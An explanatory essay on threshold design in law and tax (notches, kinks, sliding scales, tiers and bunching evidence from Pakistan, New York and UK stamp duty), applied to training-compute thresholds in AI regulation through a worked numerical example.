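# Graduated obligations instead of single thresholds: do sliding scales and tiers reduce the incentive to stay below the line?

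## Thresholds, sudden jumps and gradual schedules

Many legal duties apply only once an actor reaches a certain size, called the threshold. A British business must register for value-added tax (VAT, a sales tax that businesses collect and pass on to the state) once its taxable sales exceed £90,000 over a rolling twelve months (VATupdate, 2024). The Americans with Disabilities Act covers only employers with 15 or more staff. Usually the full duty applies as soon as an actor crosses the threshold, and none of it applies below.

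That rewards staying just below the threshold. A trader with sales of £89,000 who takes on one more customer may end the year poorer. Lawmakers can instead let a duty grow gradually with size, break it into several steps, or give an actor time to adjust after crossing the line. Each of these makes the law more complicated, and some duties can't be divided, since a company either files a particular form or does not. Tax economists have argued over such designs for decades, and people drafting laws on artificial intelligence have more recently run into the same problem.

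### Why small actors are exempt

The standard case for exempting small actors rests on fixed costs. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* illustrates this with a hypothetical rule that basketball shoes must limit how high a player can jump, to prevent injuries on landing. Every manufacturer has to find out what the rule requires and redesign its shoes, whether it sells a thousand pairs or a million. Only the cost of the extra material grows with output. The benefit of fewer injured players also grows with output, but starts from zero.

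If a rule has a fixed cost F, a further cost a per unit of size and a benefit b per unit of size, applying it to an actor of size S costs F + aS and yields bS. The cost exceeds the benefit whenever S is smaller than F/(b − a). For example, if the fixed cost is $10,000, the further cost $50 per employee and the benefit $250 per employee, the break-even size is 50 employees. Regulating a firm of ten would cost $10,500 for a benefit of $2,500. Bradford shows that some exemption still makes sense when the cost and benefit curves are not straight lines, provided that the rule is worthwhile overall and has some fixed cost, and that the exemption costs nothing to run.

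The state also has fixed costs. Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, point out that auditing a large firm takes more work than auditing a small one, but the work grows much less than output does. Exempting small firms also loses little revenue. The paper cites figures from 2007 in which 0.1% of business taxpayers in Argentina remitted 49% of the revenue, and 0.4% in Kenya remitted 61%.

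Every exemption has costs, because regulators have to police the line and firms have to work out which side of it they are on. An exemption can also keep small firms in business when they ought to merge. In one of Bradford's examples, compliance costs each of five small firms 100 and yields a benefit of 90 per firm, which favors exempting them if they stay separate. If they merged, at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350, so a total of 400 would buy a benefit of 450.

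Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because harmful work moves to them. He mentions a Chinese decision to shut down small businesses that produced far more than their share of water pollution. In his model, a firm that shrinks to escape a pollution rule pollutes more per unit but makes fewer units, so the net effect can be good or bad, and sometimes it is best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. When the lost output would have harmed nobody, shrinking only causes a loss.

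Even where an exemption is right, the break-even formula only helps to decide where to put the threshold, not how the duty should begin there. In the example above, regulating a firm with 50 employees costs $12,500 and produces $12,500 in benefits, so society has no net gain from including it. But the firm can avoid a $12,500 bill by employing 49 people.

### What the line measures

A threshold needs a number that officials can check. Kaplow notes that exemptions usually depend on output, revenue or employment because authorities can observe them. For Bradford, the number would ideally be whatever the rule's benefit grows with, such as hours worked for a minimum wage, money raised for a securities law, or pollutants discharged for an environmental law. Where that is hard to measure, a proxy may do. Sales can stand in for pollution if the two rise together closely enough, for example. But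 a regulated party can sometimes change a proxy without changing the thing it stands for.

AI laws most often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a proxy for how capable and therefore how dangerous the model might be. A score on a test of dangerous abilities is more closely related to the harm, but it isn't available until there is a model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Whichever number a legislature picks, it must still decide whether the whole duty starts at once when a model reaches that number.

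### Notches, kinks, sliding scales and tiers

The tax scholar Shaviro gives a clear example of a sudden jump in a 2010 blog post. A hypothetical 10% income tax applies only to people earning $100,000 or more, but to all of their income. Someone earning $99,999.99 pays nothing, and one more cent of income costs that person $10,000 in tax.

Economists call this a notch, meaning a threshold at which the total cost jumps. It is also called a "cliff edge". Suppose instead that the 10% applies only to the part of income above $100,000. The extra cent then costs a tenth of a cent, and someone on $110,000 owes $1,000 rather than the $11,000 owed under the notched tax. This is a kink, a point at which the cost of each further unit changes but the total does not jump. Almost all personal income taxes have kinks and most VATs have notches, according to Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality,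 and Partitions of Compliance*. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, estimates that at least half of the undergraduates starting a public finance class mistake the kinks in the American income tax for notches, and that about a quarter still do at the end.

The American Saver's Credit, as Slemrod describes it, had a notch at $30,000 of income for married couples. A couple with an income of $30,000 received a credit of 50% on up to $2,000 of retirement savings. At $30,001 the rate was 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost the couple $600.

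A schedule designed as a kink may also act as a notch in practice, because compliance costs (the costs of understanding a rule, documenting and filing, apart from any payment due) have a large fixed part. Kanbur and Keen observe that this fixed part affects the taxpayer exactly as a notch would. The person on $100,001 who owes ten cents of tax may still need an accountant. For a duty that consists mostly of paperwork and testing, with no tax attached, the fixed part could be nearly the whole cost.

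A sliding scale is a schedule in which a duty grows continuously with the measured quantity. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, define it as one where small changes in someone's circumstances lead to small changes in legal treatment. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, compares such relationships to a dimmer switch. If the rate on all income rises steadily from 0% at $100,000 to 10% at $200,000, someone with an income of $150,000 pays 5%, or $7,500. The stretch from $100,000 to $200,000, over which the rate rises from zero to its full level, is the phase-in range. The kinked tax is also a sliding scale, of the simplest sort, though it always comes to less than 10% of all income. Formulas of this type can work in practice. In 2010 the German marginal tax rate, the rate on the next euro earned, rose in a straight line from 14% to 24% between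 €8,004 and €13,469.

Tiers are bands, each with its own set of duties, separated by smaller notches. If the tax is 5% of all income once income reaches $100,000, and 10% of all income once it reaches $150,000, the jump is now $5,000 at the first line and $7,500 at the second. Bradford illustrates tiers with access rules for new buildings, under which small buildings need only Braille signs, medium-sized ones also need flashing alarm lights, and large ones need accessible elevators as well. The American Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with poor fuel economy has tiers so narrow that it resembles a sliding scale, but the tax still jumps from one tier to the next. Slemrod puts the average jump at about $800 for a difference of a tenth of a mile per gallon.

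The four invented schedules give these tax bills:

| Income | Notch | Kink | Sliding scale | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99,999 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $110,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 | $1,100 | $5,500 |
| $150,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

### Staying small, misreporting and splitting

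Someone who would otherwise be above a threshold can avoid it in several ways, which the law treats differently. In *Reducing Informality*, Kanbur and Keen (2015) sort the firms around a VAT threshold into five groups. The smallest firms could not reach the threshold, and the largest declare all their sales and pay the tax. The other three groups are "adjusters", who keep their sales just under the threshold, "ghosts", who sell more than the threshold but declare sales below it or none at all, and "cheats", who admit to being over the threshold but hide part of their sales.

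Adjusting is lawful, and the firm really is smaller than it would otherwise have been, so it gives up output. If the threshold depends on a product's features, the firm can change the product instead. Slemrod recounts that after Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers introduced a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

Misreporting, which covers both ghosts and cheats, is unlawful. The firm does not cut its output, but it has to conceal sales and risks penalties. A tax office that sees only the declarations cannot easily tell a ghost from an adjuster, since both report sales just under the line. The excess of firms there, which economists call bunching, may include many of both.

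Kanbur and Keen argue that if a government raises the VAT threshold a little, adjusters grow up to the new threshold and some ghosts find it worthwhile to become honest adjusters, while cheats carry on as before. In their simple model, law-abiding firms produce more and tax revenue does not change, because only the cheats and the honest large firms were paying any tax.

What Kanbur and Keen call the grouping rules determine when the law counts separate units as one, and so whether a business can lawfully split one activity into several that each stay below the line. HMRC's *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, an internal manual of the UK tax authority, describes the usual patterns. A pub may assign its drinks and its catering to different operators. A chain of launderettes may treat each location as a separate business. Some schemes use a series of companies, each trading until its turnover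 nears the threshold, when the next takes over.

Under British law, whether a separation is artificial depends on how closely financial, economic and organisational links bind the parties. HMRC can direct that the parts count as one business if it shows that the artificial separation resulted in VAT being avoided. It does not have to prove that anyone intended this. HMRC's *Cancellation in particular cases* allows a business to deregister after a split once officials have confirmed that the separation is legitimate. VATupdate lists separate bank accounts, accounting records, marketing and ownership among the signs of a legitimate split.

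Without a rule that counts related units together, people can stay under a threshold by splitting a large holding into smaller ones. In 2010 one zone of Jerusalem charged 40.68 shekels a year per square metre on apartments of up to 120 square metres, and 54.70 on every square metre of anything larger, so the annual charge jumped by about 1,682 shekels at the threshold. Slemrod had heard anecdotes of people who bought two adjoining apartments, each under the limit, and removed the walls between them.

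A company facing a training-compute threshold can likewise train a smaller model, undercount the operations, or spread the work over several models or companies.

### An example with numbers

Suppose AI developers differ only in natural size, meaning the size each would choose if there were no duty. Size could stand for training compute, staff or sales. Each unit of size earns $1 million, so a developer of size 80 earns $80 million. A developer can stay smaller than its natural size but cannot grow past it, as in Kanbur and Keen's model, where every firm has a maximum income and may choose to earn less.

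A duty begins at size 100 and costs every developer of that size or larger $20 million, while smaller developers pay nothing. Developers earn $1 million per unit of size before the duty, so one of size 100 keeps $80 million. The duty is a notch, and it is deliberately large, at a fifth of what a developer earns at the line. The $20 million figure is not taken from any actual AI law.

Three developers have natural sizes of 90, 110 and 150. Each reports its size honestly and cannot split itself in two, so its only decision is how large to be.

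## How a single costly line draws actors below it

The developer of natural size 90 never reaches the line, so it earns $90 million, the same as it would without the duty. The developer of natural size 150 can grow to full size, earn $150 million, spend $20 million on the duty and keep $130 million, which is more than the nearly $100 million it would earn by stopping just under 100. The developer of natural size 110 would keep only $90 million at full size, so it stops just short of the line and gives up about ten units of size.

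| Natural size | Keeps at full size | Keeps just under the line | Size it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $90 million | not applicable | 90 |
| 110 | $90 million | just under $100 million | just under 100 |
| 150 | $130 million | just under $100 million | 150 |

### The avoided range

A developer of natural size K (in millions of dollars) keeps K − 20 if it crosses the line and just under 100 if it doesn't. Developers with natural sizes from 100 up to 120 therefore stay below the line, because for them K − 20 is less than 100. At 120 the two choices are about equally good.

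The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let L be the line, J the jump in cost there, and g the gain from each unit of size. An actor of natural size K keeps gK − J if it crosses the line and almost gL if it stops just below. It keeps more by stopping if gK − J < gL, which means K < L + J/g. The avoided range is therefore J/g units wide. In the example, that is $20 million divided by $1 million per unit, or 20 units.

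The width of the affected range, J/g, does not depend on where the line is. If a legislature moved the line from 100 to 200 and the duty still cost $20 million, developers of natural size 200 to 220 would stop short instead. There may be fewer developers of that size, but each has the same reason to stop. A lower gain per unit widens the range, so with the line at 100 and a gain of $500,000 per unit, the same duty would hold back everyone up to size 140. If the duty also takes something from each further unit above the line, g is the gain left after that charge. Slemrod calls a jump a pure notch when the gain per unit is the same on both sides of the line, and a zigzag notch when it isn't.

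Suppose there is one developer at each whole-number natural size from 100 to 119. All twenty end up just under the line. Together they give up about $190 million of earnings to avoid $400 million in duties. If the duty were a tax, paying it would only have moved the $400 million from the developers to the state, so the lost $190 million would be waste. If the duty pays for safety tests, the net effect could be good or bad, as with the shrinking polluters in Kaplow's model.

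### Why even unresponsive actors move

The invented developers are unusually rigid, since being smaller saves them no effort. Most people who earn less also work less, which makes stopping short more attractive. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, built the standard model of this choice, and Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, sets it out in full. Each person picks the earnings z that maximize

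u = z − T(z) − [n/(1 + 1/e)] × (z/n)^(1 + 1/e)

Here T(z) is the tax on those earnings, and the last term is the cost of the effort behind them. Ability, n, equals what the person would earn if there were no tax. The elasticity e measures how strongly people respond to incentives, as the percentage by which earnings rise when the share people keep of each extra unit of income rises by 1%. Under a flat tax rate t, the best choice is z = n(1 − t)^e.

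A notch at earnings of z* draws in people who would otherwise have earned somewhat more. Among them, the marginal buncher is the person who would have earned the most without the notch, and is indifferent between stopping at z* and choosing the best point above it. Everyone who would have earned between z* and that amount strictly prefers to stop at z*. Nobody chooses to earn just above z*, so the distribution of earnings has a spike at z* and a hole to the right of it.

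The first part of the hole is the strictly dominated range, where a person works more than at z* and takes home less, which makes them worse off however they weigh money against leisure. Its width is again J/g, the jump in tax divided by the share the person keeps of each further unit of income. In Pakistan in the late 2000s, a self-employed person with an income of 500,000 rupees paid 10% and kept 450,000. Someone with 510,000 rupees paid 12.5% of the whole amount and kept 446,250. The tax jumped by 12,500 rupees at the threshold and people kept 87.5% of each further rupee, so the dominated range was 12,500/0.875, or 14,286 rupees wide.

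In this model, the avoided range is at least as wide as the dominated range, even for people whose elasticity is zero. The invented developers have zero elasticity, so they would ignore any small change in what they keep per unit, but those with natural sizes up to 120 still stop short. A little responsiveness widens the range quickly. With the same $20 million jump, the model's marginal developer has a natural size of about 131 at an elasticity of 0.1 and about 161 at 0.5.

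A kink, by contrast, never stops an actor with zero elasticity at the line. If developers had to give up 20 cents of every dollar earned above $100 million, the developer whose natural size is $110 million would keep $108 million at full size, against $100 million at the line. It has no reason to stop there, because each further dollar it earns still adds to what it keeps. The only actors who stop at a kink are those for whom the extra effort was barely worthwhile before.

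In 2010 Emmanuel Saez showed how to work backwards from bunching at a kink to the elasticity. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, restate his result, which in the notation used here is

e = ln[(z* + Δz*)/z*] ÷ ln[(1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁)]

The kink is at z*, and Δz* is how much more the marginal buncher would have earned without it. The tax rate on the next unit of income is t₀ below the kink and t₁ above it, so people keep shares of 1 − t₀ and 1 − t₁. The natural logarithm, ln, converts each ratio to approximately a percentage change. The elasticity is the percentage by which the marginal buncher cuts earnings, divided by the percentage by which the share kept falls.

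Dutz and colleagues applied this to self-employed Norwegians, whose top tax bracket began at about 912,500 kroner (roughly $110,000). After income tax and value-added tax, people kept about 45.1% of each additional krone below that point and 42.7% above it, a fall of about 5.5%. The size of the spike implies that the marginal buncher earned about 4,000 kroner, or 0.43%, less than they otherwise would have. Dividing 0.43 by 5.5 gives an elasticity of about 0.08.

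Saez's formula assumes that everyone has the same elasticity and that nobody works more because the tax has made them poorer. The Norwegian data are inconsistent with that pair of assumptions. When Dutz and colleagues relaxed both, they still found that the average elasticity was at most 0.161, so the response to this kink was small with or without them.

### Counting the actors who moved

Nobody can observe how many actors would be just below a line if the line did not exist, so economists estimate that number from how many actors are further from the line.

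1. They sort actors into narrow bins by size and count each bin. Waseem used bins of 500 rupees.
2. They set aside a range on both sides of the line, the excluded range, where the line may have changed people's choices.
3. They fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside that range and extend it across the gap. This is the counterfactual, the estimate of what the counts would have been.
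4. They subtract. Below the line, the actual count minus the curve is the excess mass, or bunching. Above the line, the curve minus the actual count is the missing mass.
5. They divide the excess by the height of the curve at the line, which tells them how far up the bunchers came from.

Suppose the line is at size 100, where there would normally be three developers per unit of size, and there are 60 more developers just below it than expected. Those 60 would normally fill the 20 units above the line, so the largest developer that shrank to stay below it would otherwise have been at about 120.

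The bottom of the excluded range is usually easy to see because the spike is sharp, but the top is harder to see because the missing mass thins out gradually. Waseem started with a range that ended close to the line and widened it in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass equaled the excess. The two should be equal because the extra actors in the spike moved there from above the line.

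The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide for researchers, names two assumptions behind estimates based on bunching. Actors must move in only one direction and within a limited distance of the line, and the distribution that would exist without the line must have a regular shape that can be inferred from counts farther away. The second assumption is more doubtful. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the underlying distribution could have any shape, the amount of bunching cannot reveal the elasticity, which measures how strongly actors respond. A large spike may mean that actors are very responsive, or that unusually many of them would have been just above the line anyway. Researchers can narrow down the elasticity if they know something about the distribution's shape in advance, for example that firm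 sizes tend to follow a log-normal distribution.

Small choices in fitting the curve can also change the estimate a great deal. Another chapter of Waseem's thesis studies Pakistani companies, which paid either 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was higher, so the schedule had a kink where profits were 1.43% of turnover. His main estimate of bunching there, which leaves out four bins on each side of the kink, is 4.44 times the expected height of the curve. Leaving out one bin on each side gives 1.83, and leaving out five gives 2.23. With the excluded range held fixed, changing the order of the polynomial moves the estimate between 3.92 and 6.05. The companies clearly bunched, but forecasts of another tax's effect based on the size of the spike would vary widely with these choices.

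Round numbers can also make bunching look larger than it is, because legislatures often set thresholds at round numbers and people who keep poor records often report them. About 60% of Pakistan's self-employed filers declared an income in exact thousands of rupees, and a naive count would treat everyone who declared 500,000 as a buncher. Waseem therefore analyzed the other 40% separately. For the full sample, he compared the spike at each notch with the spikes at equally round numbers where the tax did not change.

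Economists use "frictions" to mean whatever stops people from doing what would be best for them, such as fixed contracts, inattention or the trouble of rearranging their affairs. At a kink, a small spike could come from responsive people who face large frictions or from unresponsive people who face none. A notch allows a check, because the dominated range would be empty without frictions. If a fraction a of the expected number are still there, Waseem treats a as the share of people whom frictions hold in place, and divides the observed bunching by 1 − a to estimate what it would be without them. If half remain, the estimate is about twice the observed bunching. It is probably still too low, because people further above the line have less to gain from moving, so a smaller obstacle is enough to stop them.

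Some people respond to the line without landing exactly at it. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models the blurred spikes and half-empty ranges that result. Most studies also use data from a single year. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2024) shows that this can mislead if people's choices persist from year to year or if people near the line disappear from the data.

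### Thirteen notches in the Pakistani income tax

Economists have looked for bunching at many kinds of line, including a Finnish sales-tax threshold, a French staff-size threshold and the bands of British stamp duty. Pakistan's income tax suited this method unusually well. Each bracket applied a single rate to a person's whole income, so the edge of every bracket was a notch. The self-employed faced 13 notches, with rates rising from 0% to 25%, and wage earners faced 20, with rates rising from 0% to 20%. Waseem had all of the roughly four million personal returns filed for the tax years 2006 to 2009.

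Incomes piled up below every notch he examined and thinned out above it. Among self-employed people who did not round their incomes, the excess below the notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number of people expected in a single 500-rupee bin. The thinning extended 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above each notch. Wage earners bunched much less, with an excess of 0.3 to 0.8 times the expected number, but their notches were also smaller.

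The line at 500,000 rupees (then roughly $6,000 to $8,000) affected the two groups as follows:

| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax on crossing the line | 12,500 rupees | 5,000 rupees |
| Width of the dominated range | 14,286 rupees | 5,236 rupees |
| Share still in the dominated range | 51% | 89% |
| Estimated cut in earnings without frictions | 30,500 rupees | 11,000 rupees |
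| Estimated elasticity | 0.062 | 0.035 |

Across the notches that Waseem measured in detail, 51% to 86% of the self-employed who would have been in the dominated range without the notch stayed there, as did 87% to 91% of wage earners, even though they could have worked less and taken home more. Wage earners with fixed hours and a fixed salary often can't adjust within the year, and they have little room to understate their salary because their employer reports it to the tax office. The self-employed had more control over the income they reported, by honest and dishonest means.

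Mistakes also help explain why some people reported incomes in the dominated ranges. About 15% to 30% of self-employed people in those ranges filed returns on which the tax they calculated did not match the income they declared, compared with about 5% to 10% of those in the bunching ranges. People also learned to avoid the dominated ranges. In any one year, about 2% of all self-employed filers had incomes in one, but among those who filed every year, only 0.02% did so four years running.

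The elasticities are small. At 0.062, a 10% rise in the share of income people keep would raise their earnings by about 0.6%. But without frictions, the same people would have given up as much as 30,500 rupees, or 6% of their income, to stay under the line. The main problem with notches, according to Kleven and Waseem, is that actors who would hardly react to an ordinary tax rise react strongly to a jump.

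The estimates cover only people who filed returns, in a country where fewer than 2% of working-age people were registered taxpayers. Those who filed may have been more honest than most. The estimates also exclude anyone who left the tax system altogether.

It is hard to dispute that the notches caused the bunching. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier draft of the same study, Kleven and Waseem (2012) followed a 2008 reform that let wage earners choose a kinked schedule over the notched one. Where the reform in effect removed a notch, both the spike and the hole disappeared. Any bunching at the new kinks was too small to distinguish from chance. Their comparison of taxable income with employer-reported wages also suggests that about two-thirds of wage earners' response was a real change in earnings rather than in what they declared.

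People responded to other lines in the same tax code. Anyone who made at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it, which raised their tax rate by about six percentage points on average. Waseem found far more people than expected just under 50%, and the most responsive had cut their self-employed share by about 37 percentage points. Some people declared a share of exactly 50%, even though the higher rates applied there. They may have split their income evenly on the form or misread which side of the line 50% was on.

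AI developers are probably better compared to the self-employed than to salaried workers. A company that plans a large training run decides its size in advance and can pay for legal advice, so it is less likely than a salaried clerk to end up just above a costly line by accident.

### Sales that vanished above $1 million

New York charges a "mansion tax" of 1% on homes that sell for $1 million or more, and New Jersey introduced the same tax in August 2004. The tax applies to the whole price, so raising the price from $999,999 to $1,000,000 adds $10,000 in tax for the buyer. Kopczuk and Munroe (2015), in *Mansion Tax*, studied sales records from both states.

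Sales bunched heavily just below $1 million, and in New Jersey the spike appeared as soon as the tax did. About as many sales moved down to the line as would otherwise have occurred between $1,000,000 and $1,020,000, so the most affected sellers cut their price by roughly twice the tax. Kopczuk and Munroe don't think sellers were taking the difference in cash, because listings in New York City showed a distortion of similar size when homes were first advertised, before there was a buyer to collude with. The bunching was somewhat weaker among new buildings that sold after completion, when it was too late to change them, which suggests that some developers adjust the home itself to suit the price.

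Kopczuk and Munroe then compared the spike in sales below $1 million with the hole above it. The two would have been the same size if every affected sale had moved below the line. In New York City there were about 1,150 extra sales below the line and about 3,490 missing above it, a net loss of about 2,340. Elsewhere in the paper they put the loss at 2,800, or 0.7% of the 380,000 sales in the period.

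Any tax on sales stops those where buyer and seller together gain less than the tax. Kopczuk and Munroe had already allowed for this by measuring the hole just above $1 million against sales well above that price, which also bear the tax. The sales missing from the hole would have been worth making even with the tax, and would probably have gone through at a price further from the line. They call this unraveling, and explain that both sides have a reason to wait. A seller who would have to take a large price cut may rent the home out or keep it, and a buyer can go on looking for one of the bargains just below $1 million.

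Unraveling also undermines Waseem's procedure, which widens the excluded range until the missing mass equals the excess. That is valid only if everyone who left the hole moved to the spike. The procedure also treats an empty dominated range as a sign that people face few frictions, when some of them may have given up altogether. The invented developers can't give up, because each must choose some size. A real developer whose project falls just above a costly line could also postpone or drop it, and a count of the projects just below the line would not include it.

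## Turning the jump into a slope

Suppose the legislature keeps the $20 million duty for large developers but phases it in gradually. The duty is zero at size 100, rises in a straight line to $20 million at size 150, and then stays the same. Each unit of growth within this 50-unit phase-in range adds $0.4 million to the duty but still earns $1 million, so the developer ends up $0.6 million better off and has no reason to stop at 100. The developer of natural size 110, which stopped just short of the notch, now grows to full size, spends $4 million on the duty and keeps $106 million.

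That works only if the slope is gentle enough. If the duty rises from zero to $20 million between sizes 100 and 110, each unit adds $2 million to the duty but earns only $1 million. A developer that grows from 100 to 110 keeps $90 million instead of $100 million, and must reach 120 to keep $100 million again. Every developer of natural size up to 120 therefore still stops at 100, as it did under the notch.

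### How wide the slope must be

Let D be the full duty, W the width of the phase-in range and g the gain from each unit of size. Each unit of growth adds D/W to the duty, so growing always pays if D/W < g, which means W > D/g. In the example, the range must be wider than $20 million divided by $1 million per unit, or 20 units.

This minimum equals the width of the range that developers avoid under the notch. If the phase-in range is narrower, a developer that has grown past the end of it keeps gK − D, the same as it would above a notch, and compares that with what it would keep at the line, which is also the same as under a notch. So a slope that is slightly too steep holds back as many developers as a sudden jump.

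A legislature usually won't know g, which also differs between actors. A developer that gains only $250,000 from each unit would still stop at the line under the 50-unit slope, and would need a phase-in range of more than 80 units to keep growing. If the law is to hold nobody back, the range must be wide enough for the actors that gain least from growth.

The shape of the slope also matters. A straight line over 25 units adds $0.8 million per unit, which is gentle enough. But a legislature might prefer to start with a lower rate, putting $5 million of the duty in the first half of the range and $15 million in the second. The second half would then cost $1.2 million per unit, and developers of natural size 112.5 to 127.5 would stop in the middle of the slope.

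The example so far assumes that each unit earns as much as the one before. For most real actors the last bit of growth is barely worth the trouble, so even a gentle slope will discourage some of it. The 50-unit slope takes 40% of what each further unit earns, so in Kleven and Waseem's model developers with an elasticity of 0.1 choose to be about 5% smaller than their natural size. Those of natural size 100 to 105 bunch at exactly 100, as expected at a kink, because they owe nothing below that point and have no reason to shrink further. With the notch and the same elasticity, developers of natural size up to about 131 stop at 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, the upper limit is about 129 with the kink and 161 with the notch.

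### What a slope costs

The slope weakens the incentive to grow across the whole phase-in range. With an elasticity of 0.1, developers of natural size up to about 153 build fewer units, including a few just past the end of the range who cut back into it to reduce their duty. The notch affected no developer above 131, but it affected some far more. A developer of natural size 131 gave up 31 units at the notch, while no developer on the slope gives up more than eight. With one developer at each whole-number natural size, the total given up is roughly 325 units on the slope and roughly 500 at the notch.

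A wider range takes less from each unit but affects more developers. A schedule can also be steeper than it looks. Under the sliding tax in the first section, the rate on all income rose from 0% at $100,000 to 10% at $200,000. Someone just below $200,000 pays almost 30 cents on the next dollar, because that dollar is taxed and also raises the rate on all their other income, while someone just above $200,000 pays 10 cents.

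The other drawback is that large developers do less of what the duty requires, or small ones have to do some of it. The arithmetic is simplest if developers again have zero elasticity. With the notch, the twenty developers with natural sizes from 100 to 119 pay nothing and the thirty from 120 to 149 pay $20 million each, or $600 million in all. With the slope from 100 to 150, the same fifty developers pay $490 million. The duty raises $110 million less, but the developers recover the $190 million of earnings they gave up to stay below the notch.

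If the legislature wants everyone above 100 to bear the full duty, it can start the slope at 50 and end it at 100. The developer of natural size 90 then owes $16 million. This version therefore covers some of the small actors that would be exempt under Bradford's argument. The table shows what each of the three developers keeps.

| Natural size | Notch at 100 | Slope from 100 to 150 | Slope from 100 to 110 | Slope from 50 to 100 |
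|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million | $74 million |
| 110 | just under $100 million, by stopping | $106 million | $100 million, by stopping | $90 million |
| 150 | $130 million | $130 million | $130 million | $130 million |

All of this assumes that the obligation can be divided. Finland phased in its sales tax for small firms, but they kept bunching at the threshold because the paperwork still began all at once. Stamp duty is a more favorable test because home buyers pay it once and in money.

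### The British stamp duty reform

Until December 2014, people buying a home in Britain paid stamp duty land tax (SDLT, usually called stamp duty) at a single rate on the whole price. From 4 December each rate applied only to the part of the price within its band, as HMRC's *Stamp duty land tax* explains. The government changed the rates at the same time. Scanlon, Whitehead and Blanc (2017), in *A taxing question*, set out the two schedules:

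| Old price band | Rate on the whole price | New price band | Rate on the part in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £125,000 | 0% | Up to £125,000 | 0% |
| £125,001 to £250,000 | 1% | £125,001 to £250,000 | 2% |
| £250,001 to £500,000 | 3% | £250,001 to £925,000 | 5% |
| £500,001 to £1 million | 4% | £925,001 to £1.5 million | 10% |
| £1 million to £2 million | 5% | Over £1.5 million | 12% |
| Over £2 million | 7% | | |

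Under the old schedule, the tax was 1% of the whole price for a home sold at £250,000 and 3% for one sold at £250,001, so it jumped from £2,500 to £7,500. A buyer with £255,000 to spend, including the tax, could offer at most £250,000, because any higher price would have brought the total to more than £257,500. The same limit applied to anyone with a budget between £252,500 and £257,500. Under the new schedule, the tax at £250,000 is still £2,500, but each pound above that adds 5 pence, so the buyer with £255,000 can offer about £252,400.

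The new tax then gradually catches up with the old. According to the UK Housing Review's *Help with housing costs* (2017), both come to £15,000 on a £500,000 home. In effect, the reform spread the £5,000 jump at £250,000 over the next £250,000 of the price. A seller gains about a pound from each further pound of price, so the minimum width for the phase-in was about £5,000. The actual range was about fifty times as wide.

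### Before the reform

Best and Kleven (2018), in *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes*, studied every property sale in the UK from 2004 to 2012 and found that the tax strongly distorted prices, the number of sales and their timing. Borbely (2021), in *Limiting the distortionary effects of transaction taxes*, measured bunching in Scotland from April 2012 to December 2014, the last years of the old schedule. Sales in the £5,000 price band just under each threshold were about 1.5 times the expected number at £125,000, 2.5 times at £250,000, and 2.8 times at both £500,000 and £1 million.

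The hole in sales extended £15,000 to £20,000 above each line, even though the tax jumped by only £5,000 at both £250,000 and £500,000. Some sellers must have cut the price by much more than the tax they saved the buyer. One explanation, from Best and Kleven's model, is that buyers have to pay stamp duty in cash and can't add it to the mortgage. For a buyer who can borrow 90% of the price, £5,000 less for the deposit means £50,000 less to spend on a home. Borbely estimates that bunching and missing sales in Scotland cost the state about £11.9 million a year, or 22% of what it would otherwise have collected in the affected price ranges.

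The higher transfer tax rate above £250,000 kept some British homeowners from moving. Hilber and Lyytikäinen (2017), in *Transfer Taxes and Household Mobility*, used a survey that followed about 10,000 households to compare homeowners who valued their homes at just over £250,000 with those just under. Without the higher rate, about 7% of those above the line would have moved in a given year. The rate lowered this by 2.6 percentage points, or 37%. It reduced only short-distance moves and moves for housing reasons, and people still moved for new jobs.

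### After the reform

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, expected the reform to fill in what it called the "dead zones" above the old thresholds. Its paper *The impact of the reforms to the taxation of property transactions* (2014) noted that sales would still cluster at round prices.

Scotland provides the best test. In April 2015 it replaced the British tax with its own, which also charges each rate only on the part of the price above a line. The rates are 2% above £145,000, 5% above £250,000, 10% above £325,000 and 12% above £750,000. Borbely repeated his measurements on sales from June 2015 to December 2017. The table shows the excess sales at each line, as a multiple of the number he would have expected in an average £5,000 band nearby.

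| Line | Excess at the old notch | Excess at the new kink |
|---|---|---|
| £125,000 | 0.54 | no line |
| £145,000 | no line | none found |
| £250,000 | 1.88 | 0.27 |
| £325,000 | no line | none found |
| £500,000 | 2.59 | no line |
| £750,000 | no line | 1.27 |
| £1 million | 3.40 | no line |

Only £250,000 was a threshold under both taxes, and bunching there fell by about six-sevenths. The remaining bunching doesn't match the size of the rate increases. The rate rises most at £325,000, from 5% to 10%, but Borbely found no bunching there. He found the most at £750,000, where the rate rises by only two percentage points. Borbely suggests that £250,000 and £750,000 stick in people's minds as targets. He allowed for the general popularity of round prices, so that popularity can't be the whole explanation, but ordinary responsiveness to the tax rate fits the pattern even less well.

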